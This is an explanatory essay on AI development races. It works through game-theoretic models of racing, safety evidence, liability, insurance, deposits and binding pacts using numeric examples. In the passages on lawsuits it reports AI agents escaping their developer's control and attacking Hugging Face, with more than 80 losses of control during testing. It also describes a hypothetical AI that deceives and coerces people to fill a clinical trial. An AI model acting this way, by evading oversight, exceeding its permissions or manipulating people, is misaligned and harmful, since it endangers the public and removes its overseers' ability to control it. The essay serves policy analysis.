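After reading the evidence, two developers like this could both stop or both carry on. But if the rival is the developer that ignores other people's losses, both will carry on. The rival goes ahead whatever happens, because its expected loss is only 0.2, and the first developer goes ahead to keep up. The first developer now believes the right figure but still does better by racing, so an observer might wrongly think the evidence had failed to convince it.

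Researchers have modelled this interaction in more detail, and they disagree about how much better evidence would help.

### A loss that cancels out

The most pessimistic answer comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, which models two states that are both close to deploying artificial general intelligence. The state that deploys first pays a cost I. With probability π its AI is safe and it wins a prize V, while its rival gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are

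going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

going second: −(1 − π)D

Subtracting the second line from the first removes D. A state therefore prefers to go first whenever

πV > I.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the cost is 10, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. The state that goes first expects 80 − 200 − 10, or −130. Without a rival, it would not deploy. But the expected payoff from going second is −200, so both states hurry to go first. If the loss from a catastrophe is 2,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −330 for going first and −400 for going second, so going first is still better by 70. Tan calls the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss grows while the incentive to go first stays the same.

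This result concerns the size of the catastrophe, whereas misperceived risk concerns its probability. The probability of safety remains in the condition, but it makes surprisingly little difference. With these numbers, the states stop wanting to go first only when the chance of a safe AI falls below 10 percent. Even then, they stop because the AI probably won't deliver the prize, not because they fear catastrophe.

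Tan concludes that a warning disaster (a serious accident that people survive) wouldn't slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers pay for unsafe deployment. The response to the Hugging Face breach fits this conclusion only partly. OpenAI may have paused out of fear, which Tan's model wouldn't predict, but the common limits that Amodei then asked for would change the payoffs.

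In Tan's model, a warning can even speed up a developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AI an 80 percent chance of being safe and the rival's 75 percent. It then believes that going first lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 50 if a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if the prize were worthless. If a warning convinces it that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, the same reduction in risk is worth 100. Tan finds this reasoning in Amodei's, Musk's and Altman's explanations for building AI. Evidence about how the two systems compare, for instance that both have the same flaw, might slow such a developer.

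### What if holding back helps a little?

The loss cancels out only because Tan assumes that a state that holds back faces the same danger as one that deploys, since its rival will deploy an equally risky AI at once. Yet in the same model, AI becomes safer the longer researchers work on safety. If one state held back and its rival then felt able to take a little longer, the danger would fall.

Suppose holding back reduced the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 15 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, holding back is worth −150, which is worse than the −130 from going first. If the loss is 2,000, holding back is worth −300 and going first −330, so the state holds back. The break-even loss is 1,400, which is the advantage of 70 divided by 5 percent. Even a modest reduction in risk therefore makes the state's choice depend on the size of the catastrophe again.

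*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, builds a reduction like this into its model. Two states each choose once between racing, which gives the winner's AI a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and pausing to make it safe. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the states are equally capable and make the same choice, each wins half the time. In one of the paper's settings, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time.

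If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an expected payoff of 0.5. If it races instead, it has a 69 percent chance of a safe win and a 12.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, so racing is better only if C is below about 1.6.

If the rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18 percent chance of winning, but its AI is safe if it does win. Pausing therefore lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to 12.3 percent, which justifies giving up so much of the prize only if C is above about 8.9.

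When the loss from a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best by matching the other. Below that range both race, and above it each pauses whatever the other does. If a state couldn't reduce the danger at all by pausing alone, no loss would be large enough to make it pause while its rival raced, and the result would be the same as Tan's.

Evidence about the probability matters here too. If racing carried a 30 percent risk and gave the same advantage in speed, the two cutoffs would fall to about 0.3 and 3.1. A state that put the cost of a catastrophe at 5 would switch from matching its rival to pausing regardless. (This calculation departs from the paper's own formula, which makes a riskier race faster as well.)

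The same evidence can affect a leader and a laggard differently. Suppose the leader wins 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader will pause if C is above about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of overtaking. So if C is 2.5, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

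Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because more people see AI as dangerous. They point to open letters, new government safety institutes and a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity. But these signs don't show how a government would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, and the cutoffs depend on that comparison.

### When companies can watch and react

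Tan and Roussel's team both compare payoffs at a single decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. In the earlier example, their profits grew by 10 percent a year if both raced and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety research. Suppose the 10 percent combines a 20 percent gain from a company's own progress at full speed with a 10 percent loss from its rival's.

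If racing carries a danger below 5 percent a year, it is the only stable outcome. Between 5 and 10 percent, keeping pace is also stable, and both companies would be better off doing it. Above 10 percent, racing forever is no longer stable, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if it expects its rival never to slow down. By slowing to half speed, it gives up 10 percentage points of growth but avoids a greater danger for as long as the rival remains behind.

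This works because the danger depends only on the most advanced AI. When the leader stays at the safety threshold, there is no danger until the rival overtakes it. A company that is behind can't reduce the danger by slowing down, so it is in the position Tan describes.

Now suppose both companies believe the danger is 3 percent a year. If they learn that it is 4 percent, they keep racing. If they learn that it is 12 percent, each has a reason to slow down. If they learn that it is 7 percent, they could keep pace, but they might also carry on racing because each expects the other to. In one example of this middle range, Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader whose rival never stops racing. They calculate that slowing down until the rival catches up would leave the leader only 1.5 percent worse off than racing throughout, but that is enough to keep it racing.

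| Model | If one side holds back | Can they react to each other? | If they learn that the danger is greater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | The danger stays the same | No | They race, unless a safe AI is very unlikely |
| Roussel and colleagues | The danger falls a little | No | Pausing becomes stable, then best whatever the rival does |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The danger falls if the leader is the one holding back | Yes | Keeping pace becomes stable, then racing forever stops being stable |

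The ability to react matters because it changes what a developer gives up by going first. In Tan's example, if one state's restraint led the other to wait too, until their AI had a 95 percent chance of being safe, each would have an even chance of going first. With a catastrophe counted as a loss of 1,000, each would expect to lose only 7.5, compared with 130 from going first today. Tan rules this out by assuming that the rival will rush to deploy regardless. Tan defends the assumption by distinguishing a race already under way from an earlier stage, when restraint can be stable according to a model from the research organisation RAND.

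That may describe the last days before deployment, if each state thinks the other is about to act. It is less convincing for years of development, when companies can see each other's products and respond. Restraint by one developer probably also reduces the danger somewhat. In Gan's model of three companies, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent when one of them slows to the pace that would be best for all three. Better evidence could therefore slow the race, but perhaps only if the danger is well above the level at which all the developers would benefit from slowing down.

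### Evidence that comes too late

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even strong evidence of danger doesn't always lead to a pause. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, a pause means years of lost growth while the existing AI remains dangerous.

In an example with the same profit figures, two companies discount future profits by 15 percent a year and face an 8 percent annual risk of catastrophe whenever capability is above the safety threshold. If neither company is ahead, both will pause if safety research can catch up within about 2.3 years, and race if it would take longer. If they learn that the annual risk is 12 percent, they become willing to wait up to about 3.9 years. This finding might therefore stop them if it arrived early, but after several more years of racing, safety research could need longer than that to catch up, and they would keep racing.

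### Who knows that the other side knows?

Even if the evidence reaches every developer, they may keep racing if they don't trust each other to act on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, each company would stop if its rival did, but suspects that its rival might be one that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes, even if neither is that kind of company.

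A competitor could not distinguish a company that had missed or dismissed the evidence from one that never stops, so it matters how the evidence spreads. If an evaluator briefs two companies separately, each learns about the danger but not that the other knows about it. If both attend the same demonstration, they learn both things, but neither learns whether the other cares enough about the danger to stop.

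### Good news speeds developers up

Honest research can also lower estimates of the danger, as it did when the Manhattan Project's scientists calculated that an atomic bomb was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the US government to delay the bomb for more calculations and tests, and that he and some colleagues worried until the first test was over. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb.

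Better safety methods can have a similar effect. If companies in Gan's model learned 25 percent more from safety research each month, the chance of catastrophe at their original pace would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But knowing this, the companies would trade some of the added safety for speed. They would put 61 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 66 percent.

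### What a warning gives away

Much of the evidence about dangerous AI comes from developers' own tests, and publishing it can reveal how advanced their systems are. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the software. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

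According to Ding, public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. But news of a competitor's progress can prompt a quick response. OpenAI has said it began work on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematical problem, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a developer finds proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it, and then a rival decides whether to speed up. In the worked example, a rival that speeds up gains 10 if the developer has reached an advanced stage and nothing if it hasn't. It loses 3 either way, and another 3 if the danger is real. With no news, the rival sees a 22 percent chance that the developer is advanced, so it doesn't speed up. But advanced developers find dangers more often, and 70 percent of developers with proof of a danger are advanced. If all of them published, a warning would raise the rival's expected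 gain to 7 and its expected loss to 6, so it would speed up. The rival believes the warning, and the danger makes speeding up less attractive, but the evidence that the developer is advanced outweighs this.

Developers foresee that a rival may speed up after a warning. The advanced ones have the most to lose from a faster rival, so they keep quiet more often, which makes a warning a weaker sign of progress. Once developers act this way, the rival in the example speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. If developers can also report confidentially to the people who would fix the problem, the figure falls to 8 percent. But a confidential report can't correct a rival that underestimates the danger, because the rival never sees it.

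In Ding's model, public warnings still reduce the risk of an accident if a developer's only reason to publish them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a developer wouldn't publish a warning if it expected its rival's response to add more danger than the defenders removed. Rewards for publishing, such as publicity or subsidies, weaken this protection. If the reward is large enough, the developer publishes more warnings, its rival speeds up after each one, and the overall risk rises.

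### When it helps to see the competition

Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead matters. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, it raised the chance of disaster because the tiniest lead was enough to win. In the model by Emery and colleagues, a developer that is behind can still win by luck. Developers that discover they are close still cut corners, but those that discover they are far apart compete less. When small leads don't decide the race, the second effect is usually stronger, so the race is usually safer if all developers know each other's capabilities.

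In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing rivals' progress also helps companies keep to the pace of safety research, because each knows the other would respond if it broke away. A company that can hide its progress can build a lead before the other responds. With the same profit figures and discount rate, and a danger of 5.2 percent a year, keeping to that pace is stable only if companies can hide their progress for no more than about five months. If the danger is 6 percent, the limit is about two years. Convincing evidence of greater danger therefore means that restraint requires less close monitoring.

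Competition makes developers less willing to share either kind of information. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to encourage secrecy, which would make it harder for the public to debate the risks. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents to governments. This could give officials the evidence without revealing it to competitors. But the paper notes that test results are hard to translate into a level of risk, so two developers could accept the same result and still disagree about how dangerous the next step is.

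The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 calls for independent audits but, as Gan points out, doesn't require anyone to publish the results. If an auditor found a flaw that every company's systems share, only one company might hear of it. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, and they could share such a finding at those meetings without making it public.

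## Making developers pay for harm

Evidence can correct a developer's estimate of the risk, but the developer may still ignore losses that fall on other people. Under liability, a developer that expects to pay for the harm it does has to count that harm as its own cost, which economists call internalising it. This raises the loss in the developer's decision rule without changing its estimate of the risk.

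Tort law covers most lawsuits over harm, apart from those over broken contracts. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants to use it to reduce catastrophe risk. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), he gives the example of a driver who would have to pay for hitting someone, and so has a reason to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the danger. Weil wants an AI company to be as careful as it would be if it owned the world and stood to lose everything in it.

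### Ten times the harm

The three developers in the earlier example each gain 1 from a faster step with a true expected loss of 2. A court could raise the loss that each developer counts, or a regulator could charge each one a fee before it takes the step.

| Developer | Expected loss as it reckons now | If it counts a loss of 100 | If it counts a loss of 1,000 | If it pays 1.8 in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
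| Believes the added risk is 0.2%, counts the whole loss | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Knows the risk is 2%, bears a tenth of the loss | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Knows the risk is 2%, values the whole loss at 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

Ordinary liability stops the developer that bears a tenth of the loss. It also stops a developer with unusual values if that developer minds losing money, as it may even if it wouldn't much regret the end of humanity.

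Ordinary liability does not change the decision of a developer that underestimates the danger, because that developer already counts the full harm of 100. It would have to pay ten times the harm to choose correctly. Liability of a little over 500 would stop this particular step, but the developer would still take an equally dangerous step worth 1.5.

Tenfold damages would be a bad rule for the other two developers, because they would turn down a step worth 15 to avoid an expected loss of 2. The developer that underestimates the danger would make the same mistake once it learned the true risk. A court would therefore have to know what each developer believed and reduce the damages as evidence of the risk spread.

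A fee in advance avoids this problem because the developer pays it whatever it believes. Economists call such a fee a corrective tax. It usually covers harm to others, but some economists would also use it to cover harm that people do to themselves by mistake. A cigarette tax, for example, could cover both the effects of second-hand smoke and the damage to their own lungs that smokers underestimate. The developer that believed the added risk was 0.8 percent and counted only 40 of the 100 should pay for both kinds of harm. Its fee should be 1.68, with 1.2 for the harm to others that it leaves out and 0.48 for its mistake about the losses it does count. The common objection that the government shouldn't protect adults from their own mistakes is weak when the mistake could kill everyone else.

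A regulator can set the right fee only if it knows the risk. Weil supports carbon taxes because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, whereas two AI systems of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He prefers liability for AI because it leaves estimating the risk to the company, which knows its own system best. But if the company misjudges the risk, it will make the wrong choices.

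Liability also doesn't remove the prize for winning the race. In Gan's model, companies that took full account of the danger to their rivals but still competed for the prize faced a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Making them liable for harm to the public as well would slow them further, if they could pay the damages.

### A bill nobody can pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so any harm it does beyond the point of bankruptcy costs it nothing. As a result, companies that can't pay for all the harm they might do take too little care. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem.

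Suppose a company worth $500 billion is considering a step with a 1 percent chance of doing $50 billion of harm and a 0.1 percent chance of doing $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5.5 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, because the larger accident would cost it $500 billion at most. It also has no financial reason to spend anything on reducing the harm from the larger accident to, say, $1 trillion.

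When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Its insurance had not fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. According to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, the company warned that no single insurer may have the capacity. Nonprofits suing the company cite a later version of the filing, which they say warns that the whole insurance industry combined might not. The difference matters because insurers can share a risk that is too big for any one of them, but only if their combined capacity is enough to cover it.

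After human extinction, there would be no one left to sue the developer and no court to hear the case. A developer that expects a catastrophe to kill everyone therefore has no reason to fear paying damages for it, however large the law makes them.

Even when everyone survives, victims have to prove who caused the harm and how. In an ordinary negligence case, they must point to a reasonable precaution that would have prevented it. Weil thinks this will be hard with AI because nobody knows how to make advanced systems reliably safe. Responsibility may also be split among several companies if one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Many American states deal with this by letting a victim collect the full amount from any company responsible and leaving the companies to divide the cost. Harm that crosses borders is harder to deal with. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms,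 Bounded Law* that researchers have studied how to prevent AI harm much more than who should pay for it afterwards, especially across borders.

Some harm may never reach a court because nobody traces it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit against OpenAI, says that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face told it. If victims traced only half of such harm, companies would need to pay double in the cases that reached court to cover all the harm. Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky argued for extra damages for this reason long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

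### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts collect damages before the worst disasters, because they can't collect afterward. When an AI system causes limited harm in a way that could have been much worse, the company would also pay punitive damages (money beyond the victims' losses) for the catastrophe it risked.

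In Weil's example, a company puts an AI in charge of a clinical trial. The AI can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and a few hundred become ill. The company can pay for this harm, but when it deployed the AI, it couldn't have been sure that a failure would be this small. Damages would be highest when preventing the actual harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe, which would give the company a reason to fix the underlying problem.

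To show how courts would set punitive damages, Weil imagines a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000, for a total of 8,100. At $10 million a life, roughly what US regulators use, the damages would be $81 billion. If there were only a one-in-ten chance of a near miss that led to a lawsuit, the damages would have to be $810 billion for the company's expected payment to match the risk it took.

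Nearly all of this comes from a one in a million chance of extinction, and AI developers talk about far larger risks. If each life is worth $10 million, the lives of everyone alive are worth $80,000 trillion, so damages for any extinction risk above about 1 in 80,000 would bankrupt a company worth $1 trillion. The company would still have a strong reason to avoid a near miss, but if two systems were equally likely to have one, damages would give it no more reason to avoid the system with a 1 percent risk of extinction than the one with a 1 in 80,000 risk.

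The scheme also depends on what the company believes. A developer that thinks catastrophe is a tenth as likely as it is may underestimate near misses by the same factor. It would then expect to pay only a tenth of what it should. The first large award of damages could correct its belief, if the award came before a catastrophe.

Weil admits that some kinds of catastrophe may come without a near miss, and that companies might prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits without making a large one less likely. He worries less about juries, which he thinks only need to be roughly right on average because companies respond to the damages they expect. That is reasonable if juries err in both directions, but there is no record of past catastrophes to show whether they do.

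American law is a more immediate obstacle. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil names two gaps in the law. Victims have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are tightly limited. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the victims' compensation are constitutional. If the people in the clinical trial received $100 million, punitive damages of $81 billion would be 810 times as much. Weil told AXRP that courts probably won't close these gaps themselves. State legislatures could drop the recklessness requirement, and larger awards might be constitutional if a law gave companies clear notice of them.

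### Letting an insurer judge the danger

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, asked how to tell whether most of the danger arises because developers don't bear the harm they cause others or because they are irrational. Weil conceded that liability alone might not restrain a company that doesn't believe in the danger. He gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed existential risk. Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that a more cautious insurer also has to estimate the risk.

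Suppose a developer believes a step adds a 0.2 percent risk, and its insurer estimates 2 percent. If the policy covers the whole loss of 100, the insurer has to charge at least 2 to cover its expected payout. The step is worth only 1, so the developer doesn't take it, even though it still believes the risk is 0.2 percent. The premium works like a fee charged in advance, except that an insurer sets it instead of a regulator.

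By February 2026, Weil's plan was to require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's notice for his talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). In the 2024 interview, he said insurance policies then reached about $10 billion at most. That would pay for about 1,000 deaths. If an insurer covers only 10 of a loss of 100, a 2 percent risk of that loss has an expected cost to the insurer of only 0.2, so the developer can easily afford the premium. Insurers are judgment-proof too, and they have no reason to charge for the risk of extinction because they would never pay a claim for it.

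Insurers can also be wrong, and a developer can choose the cheapest. If five insurers made independent errors like those of the five developers in the earlier example, the lowest of their estimates would average 0.84 percent when the true risk was 2 percent. The developer could then buy cover priced at that lowest estimate and take the step. Experienced insurers raise their prices to allow for this selection, but they normally learn how much to add from past claims.

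Many insurers currently prefer not to cover AI at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. But by April 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. An AI developer can operate without insurance if it's voluntary, but a compulsory insurance rule would effectively ban the developer from operating if every insurer refused to cover it.

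Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, criticised a draft state report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of their actions. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes, so the premium won't reflect harm that the developer isn't legally required to pay for.

However, Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that making companies pay for all injuries from AI, regardless of fault, could raise insurance costs so much that it harms the people it should protect. Geistfeld leads a project on civil liability for AI, so this objection may influence future law. The objection is stronger for ordinary accidents, whose victims often have their own insurance, than for a catastrophe that nobody could insure against.

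AI companies could provide more cover by insuring each other, as operators of American nuclear power plants do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends this kind of mutual insurer. If a catastrophe bankrupted the company responsible, the rest of the industry would pay what that company still owed. Each company would have a reason to check its rivals' safety, because it would help pay for their accidents. But if the whole industry underestimated the danger, so would its insurer. The paper also recommends catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors, but these investors would ignore extinction for the same reason that people betting on it do.

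### Safety rules in advance

A safety rule can restrain a developer whatever its reason for taking too much risk. If a regulator forbids the step until the developer has passed certain tests, the rule binds both a company that underestimates the danger and one that doesn't care about it. The rule also applies before anyone is hurt, so it doesn't depend on whether the company could pay for the harm or whether courts would still work after a disaster.

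The regulator needs to know more, though. To set a fee, it has to know how large the danger is, and to write a good rule, it also has to know what would reduce that danger. Weil doubts that Congress or regulators know this better than the companies do. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because liability directly addresses the risk that companies impose on others. This is a good argument for liability when developers know the danger and leave others to bear it, but it is weaker when they don't know, because a rule based on an outsider's better estimate would protect people from the developers' mistake.

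The two can work together. For instance, a company's failure to follow an official safety standard can help victims prove negligence. Weil would also combine licences with insurance, with a regulator deciding how much cover a system needs and an insurer deciding what to charge. He wants any new safety law to state that following it doesn't protect a company from lawsuits.

### Twice the shared loss

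*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes an exact figure for how much liability would be enough. In David Tan's model, a catastrophe costs each of two states D whoever causes it, so D cancels out when a state decides whether to deploy first. Tan adds a liability P that only the state that deploys first would have to pay, and only if its AI is unsafe. With a probability π that the AI is safe, a prize V and a cost of deployment I, going first is now better only if

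πV > I + (1 − π)P.

For the two states together, deployment is worthwhile only if

πV > I + (1 − π)2D.

The two conditions are the same when P = 2D. The liability has to cover the state's own loss as well as the rival's because the state's own loss, which it already suffers, has cancelled out of its choice.

The earlier example assumed an 80 percent chance of safety, a cost of 10 and a loss of 1,000 for each state in a catastrophe. With those numbers, the liability should be 2,000, and states would deploy only for a prize above 512.5, compared with 12.5 in an unrestricted race. A smaller liability can still help. If the prize is 100, a state gains 70 by going first, and a liability above 350 removes that advantage. But Tan's figure counts only the two states' losses, so 2,000 is too little if a catastrophe would also harm the rest of the world.

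Tan concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller amount would still deter some unsafe deployment. The state would deposit money with an independent custodian before deploying and forfeit the money if it deployed without a safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. In the equation, by contrast, the state pays only if the AI is unsafe. If the state is certain to lose its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 400 deters it as much as a one-in-five chance of losing 2,000.

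The deposit also works better than liability when a state misjudges the danger. Suppose a state thinks its AI has a 98 percent chance of being safe and the prize is 100. It expects going first to be worth 88 more than going second, and expects to pay only 40 of the 2,000 liability, so it deploys. The certain loss of 400 under the deposit would stop it. But the deposit is a penalty for skipping certification, so how well it works depends on the certifier's judgement.

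Enforcement is the larger problem. The players in Tan's model are sovereign states, and no authority could make the United States or China hand over such a deposit and keep it from them. The winner in the model also dominates its rival completely, so it would be in a strong position to take its deposit back. A government could more easily require deposits from companies under its control, but foreign competitors would be free to deploy without paying one.

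### What did the developer know?

For some activities, courts make people pay for harm even if they were careful. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts to apply this rule, called strict liability, to advanced AI, but doubts they will without more persuasion. Without strict liability, victims usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the developer took less care than a reasonable person would, whether or not it noticed the danger. Recklessness is more serious, and usually means that the developer went ahead despite knowing about a serious risk, or knowing facts that made the risk obvious.

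What a developer owes can therefore depend on the reason for its conduct. A developer that honestly believes the risk is 0.2 percent may be negligent if a careful developer would have found that it was 2 percent, but it probably isn't reckless. A developer that knows the risk is 2 percent may well be reckless if it leaves others to bear that risk or cares less about the loss.

Ordinary damages are enough to correct the choices of the two developers that know the risk, but only those two are likely to face punitive damages. The developer that underestimates the danger would need to face damages of ten times the harm, yet it has the best defence against paying more than the harm itself.

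Developers' warnings about AI are therefore useful evidence against them. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced AI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) quotes warnings by Altman, Amodei and Musk, and concludes that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". It also cites Anthropic's share filing. An earlier version of that filing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

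These statements show that the companies' leaders have thought about catastrophe, but not that they knew a particular system was too dangerous to build. The oldest, by Musk and Altman, date from 2014 and 2015, before OpenAI existed. Weil says a jury should ask how risky the people who deployed a system should have thought it was, not how dangerous AI is in general.

California's case against OpenAI is closer to this standard because it concerns specific tests. The state alleges that OpenAI ran models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed test environment, and that before the attack on Hugging Face it "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI was reckless, as ignoring the signs would suggest, or negligent, as missing them would. The state also reports that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,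 which would make it harder for the company to argue that it didn't know about the danger.

Using warnings as evidence could encourage developers to keep quiet. A company that publishes research on the danger helps future plaintiffs, while one that avoids such research can say it didn't know. Courts can reduce this advantage by assuming that a company knew obvious facts. Strict liability also reduces it, because victims then don't have to prove what the company knew. If a company that sells shares conceals serious risks, its investors may also sue.

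The nonprofits may not need to prove recklessness because they want a court to order the companies to stop development, not to pay punitive damages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including using AI to improve itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. An order would work whether the companies misjudge the risk, leave others to bear it or value the outcome differently, even though they could never pay for a catastrophe. But a judge would have to decide, before any catastrophe had happened, that the danger justified stopping development. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

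Other cases seek narrower limits. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida has asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want financial penalties and an order against self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. These cases apply only to OpenAI, so its rivals could use the delay to get ahead. In response to Florida, OpenAI said it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". The nonprofits' suit would bind five American competitors, but it doesn't name any Chinese developer.

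## Binding agreements and common rules

An agreement could cover every developer in the race, including those that a lawsuit can't reach, but only if each of them wants to sign it.

Suppose two developers each value survival at 100. Each developer that races instead of holding back adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, so the risk rises by 20 points if both race. A developer that holds back loses 5 from slower growth. If it holds back alone, it also loses 8 in business to its rival.

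A developer that held back alone would avoid an expected loss of 10 but give up 13, so it races. If both hold back, each avoids an expected loss of 20 and gives up only 5, because neither loses business to the other. Each is then better off by 15. An agreement can therefore remove the costs that developers impose on each other, because each holds back on the condition that the other does too.

This works only if each developer, given its own beliefs, prefers both holding back to both racing. The table shows what happens when the two developers are alike.

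| The two developers | Expected loss each thinks a pact avoids | Gain each expects from a pact | Do they sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know that racing adds 20 points | 20 | 15 | Yes |
| Believe it adds 1 point when it really adds 20 | 1 | −4 | No |
| Know that it adds 20 points but value survival at only 10 | 2 | −3 | No |
| Know that it adds 3 points, and are right | 3 | −2 | No |

If all developers underestimate the risk, they won't ask for an agreement, because they see no problem for it to solve. Good evidence would move them from the second row to the first, which may have happened before the calls for pacing in 2026.

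In the last row, the developers are right to race by their own standards, and racing even serves their joint interest. But if a catastrophe would cost the rest of the world 10,000, their race costs outsiders an expected 300. Outsiders could afford to pay each developer a little over 2 to stop, but they would need someone to negotiate for them, in practice a government.

### Paying a developer that isn't worried

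Now suppose the two developers disagree about how much risk racing adds. One believes it adds 20 points, so it expects to gain 15 from a pact. The other believes it adds 1 point, so it expects to lose 4. The worried developer can pay the other to sign, and any payment between 4 and 15 leaves both better off by their own estimates. With a payment of 10, the worried developer expects to gain 5 and the unworried one 6.

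Two developers can make a binding pact not to race without first settling their disagreement about the risk. Without payments between them, both must believe that racing adds more than 5 points of catastrophe risk, so the less worried developer decides whether there is a pact. With payments, their estimates only have to add up to more than 10, so the average estimate matters instead of the lowest, and the more optimistic developer has less influence over the pace of development.

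However, two developers can agree to a pact that is bad for both. If racing really adds only 1 point, each loses 4 by holding back, and the worried developer also loses what it paid its rival.

The bargain looks the same if the developers differ in their values. Suppose both know that racing adds 20 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but the second values survival at only 5. It expects to avoid a loss of 1 by joining the pact but to give up 5, so it again wants at least 4 to sign. The first developer can make the same offer without knowing why its rival is unworried.

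A rival's reason for racing matters once new evidence arrives. Suppose both developers learn that racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A rival that had underestimated the risk now expects to gain 35 from the pact and would sign without payment. A rival that values survival at 5 expects the pact to spare it a loss of only 2, so it would still need a payment of at least 3 to sign.

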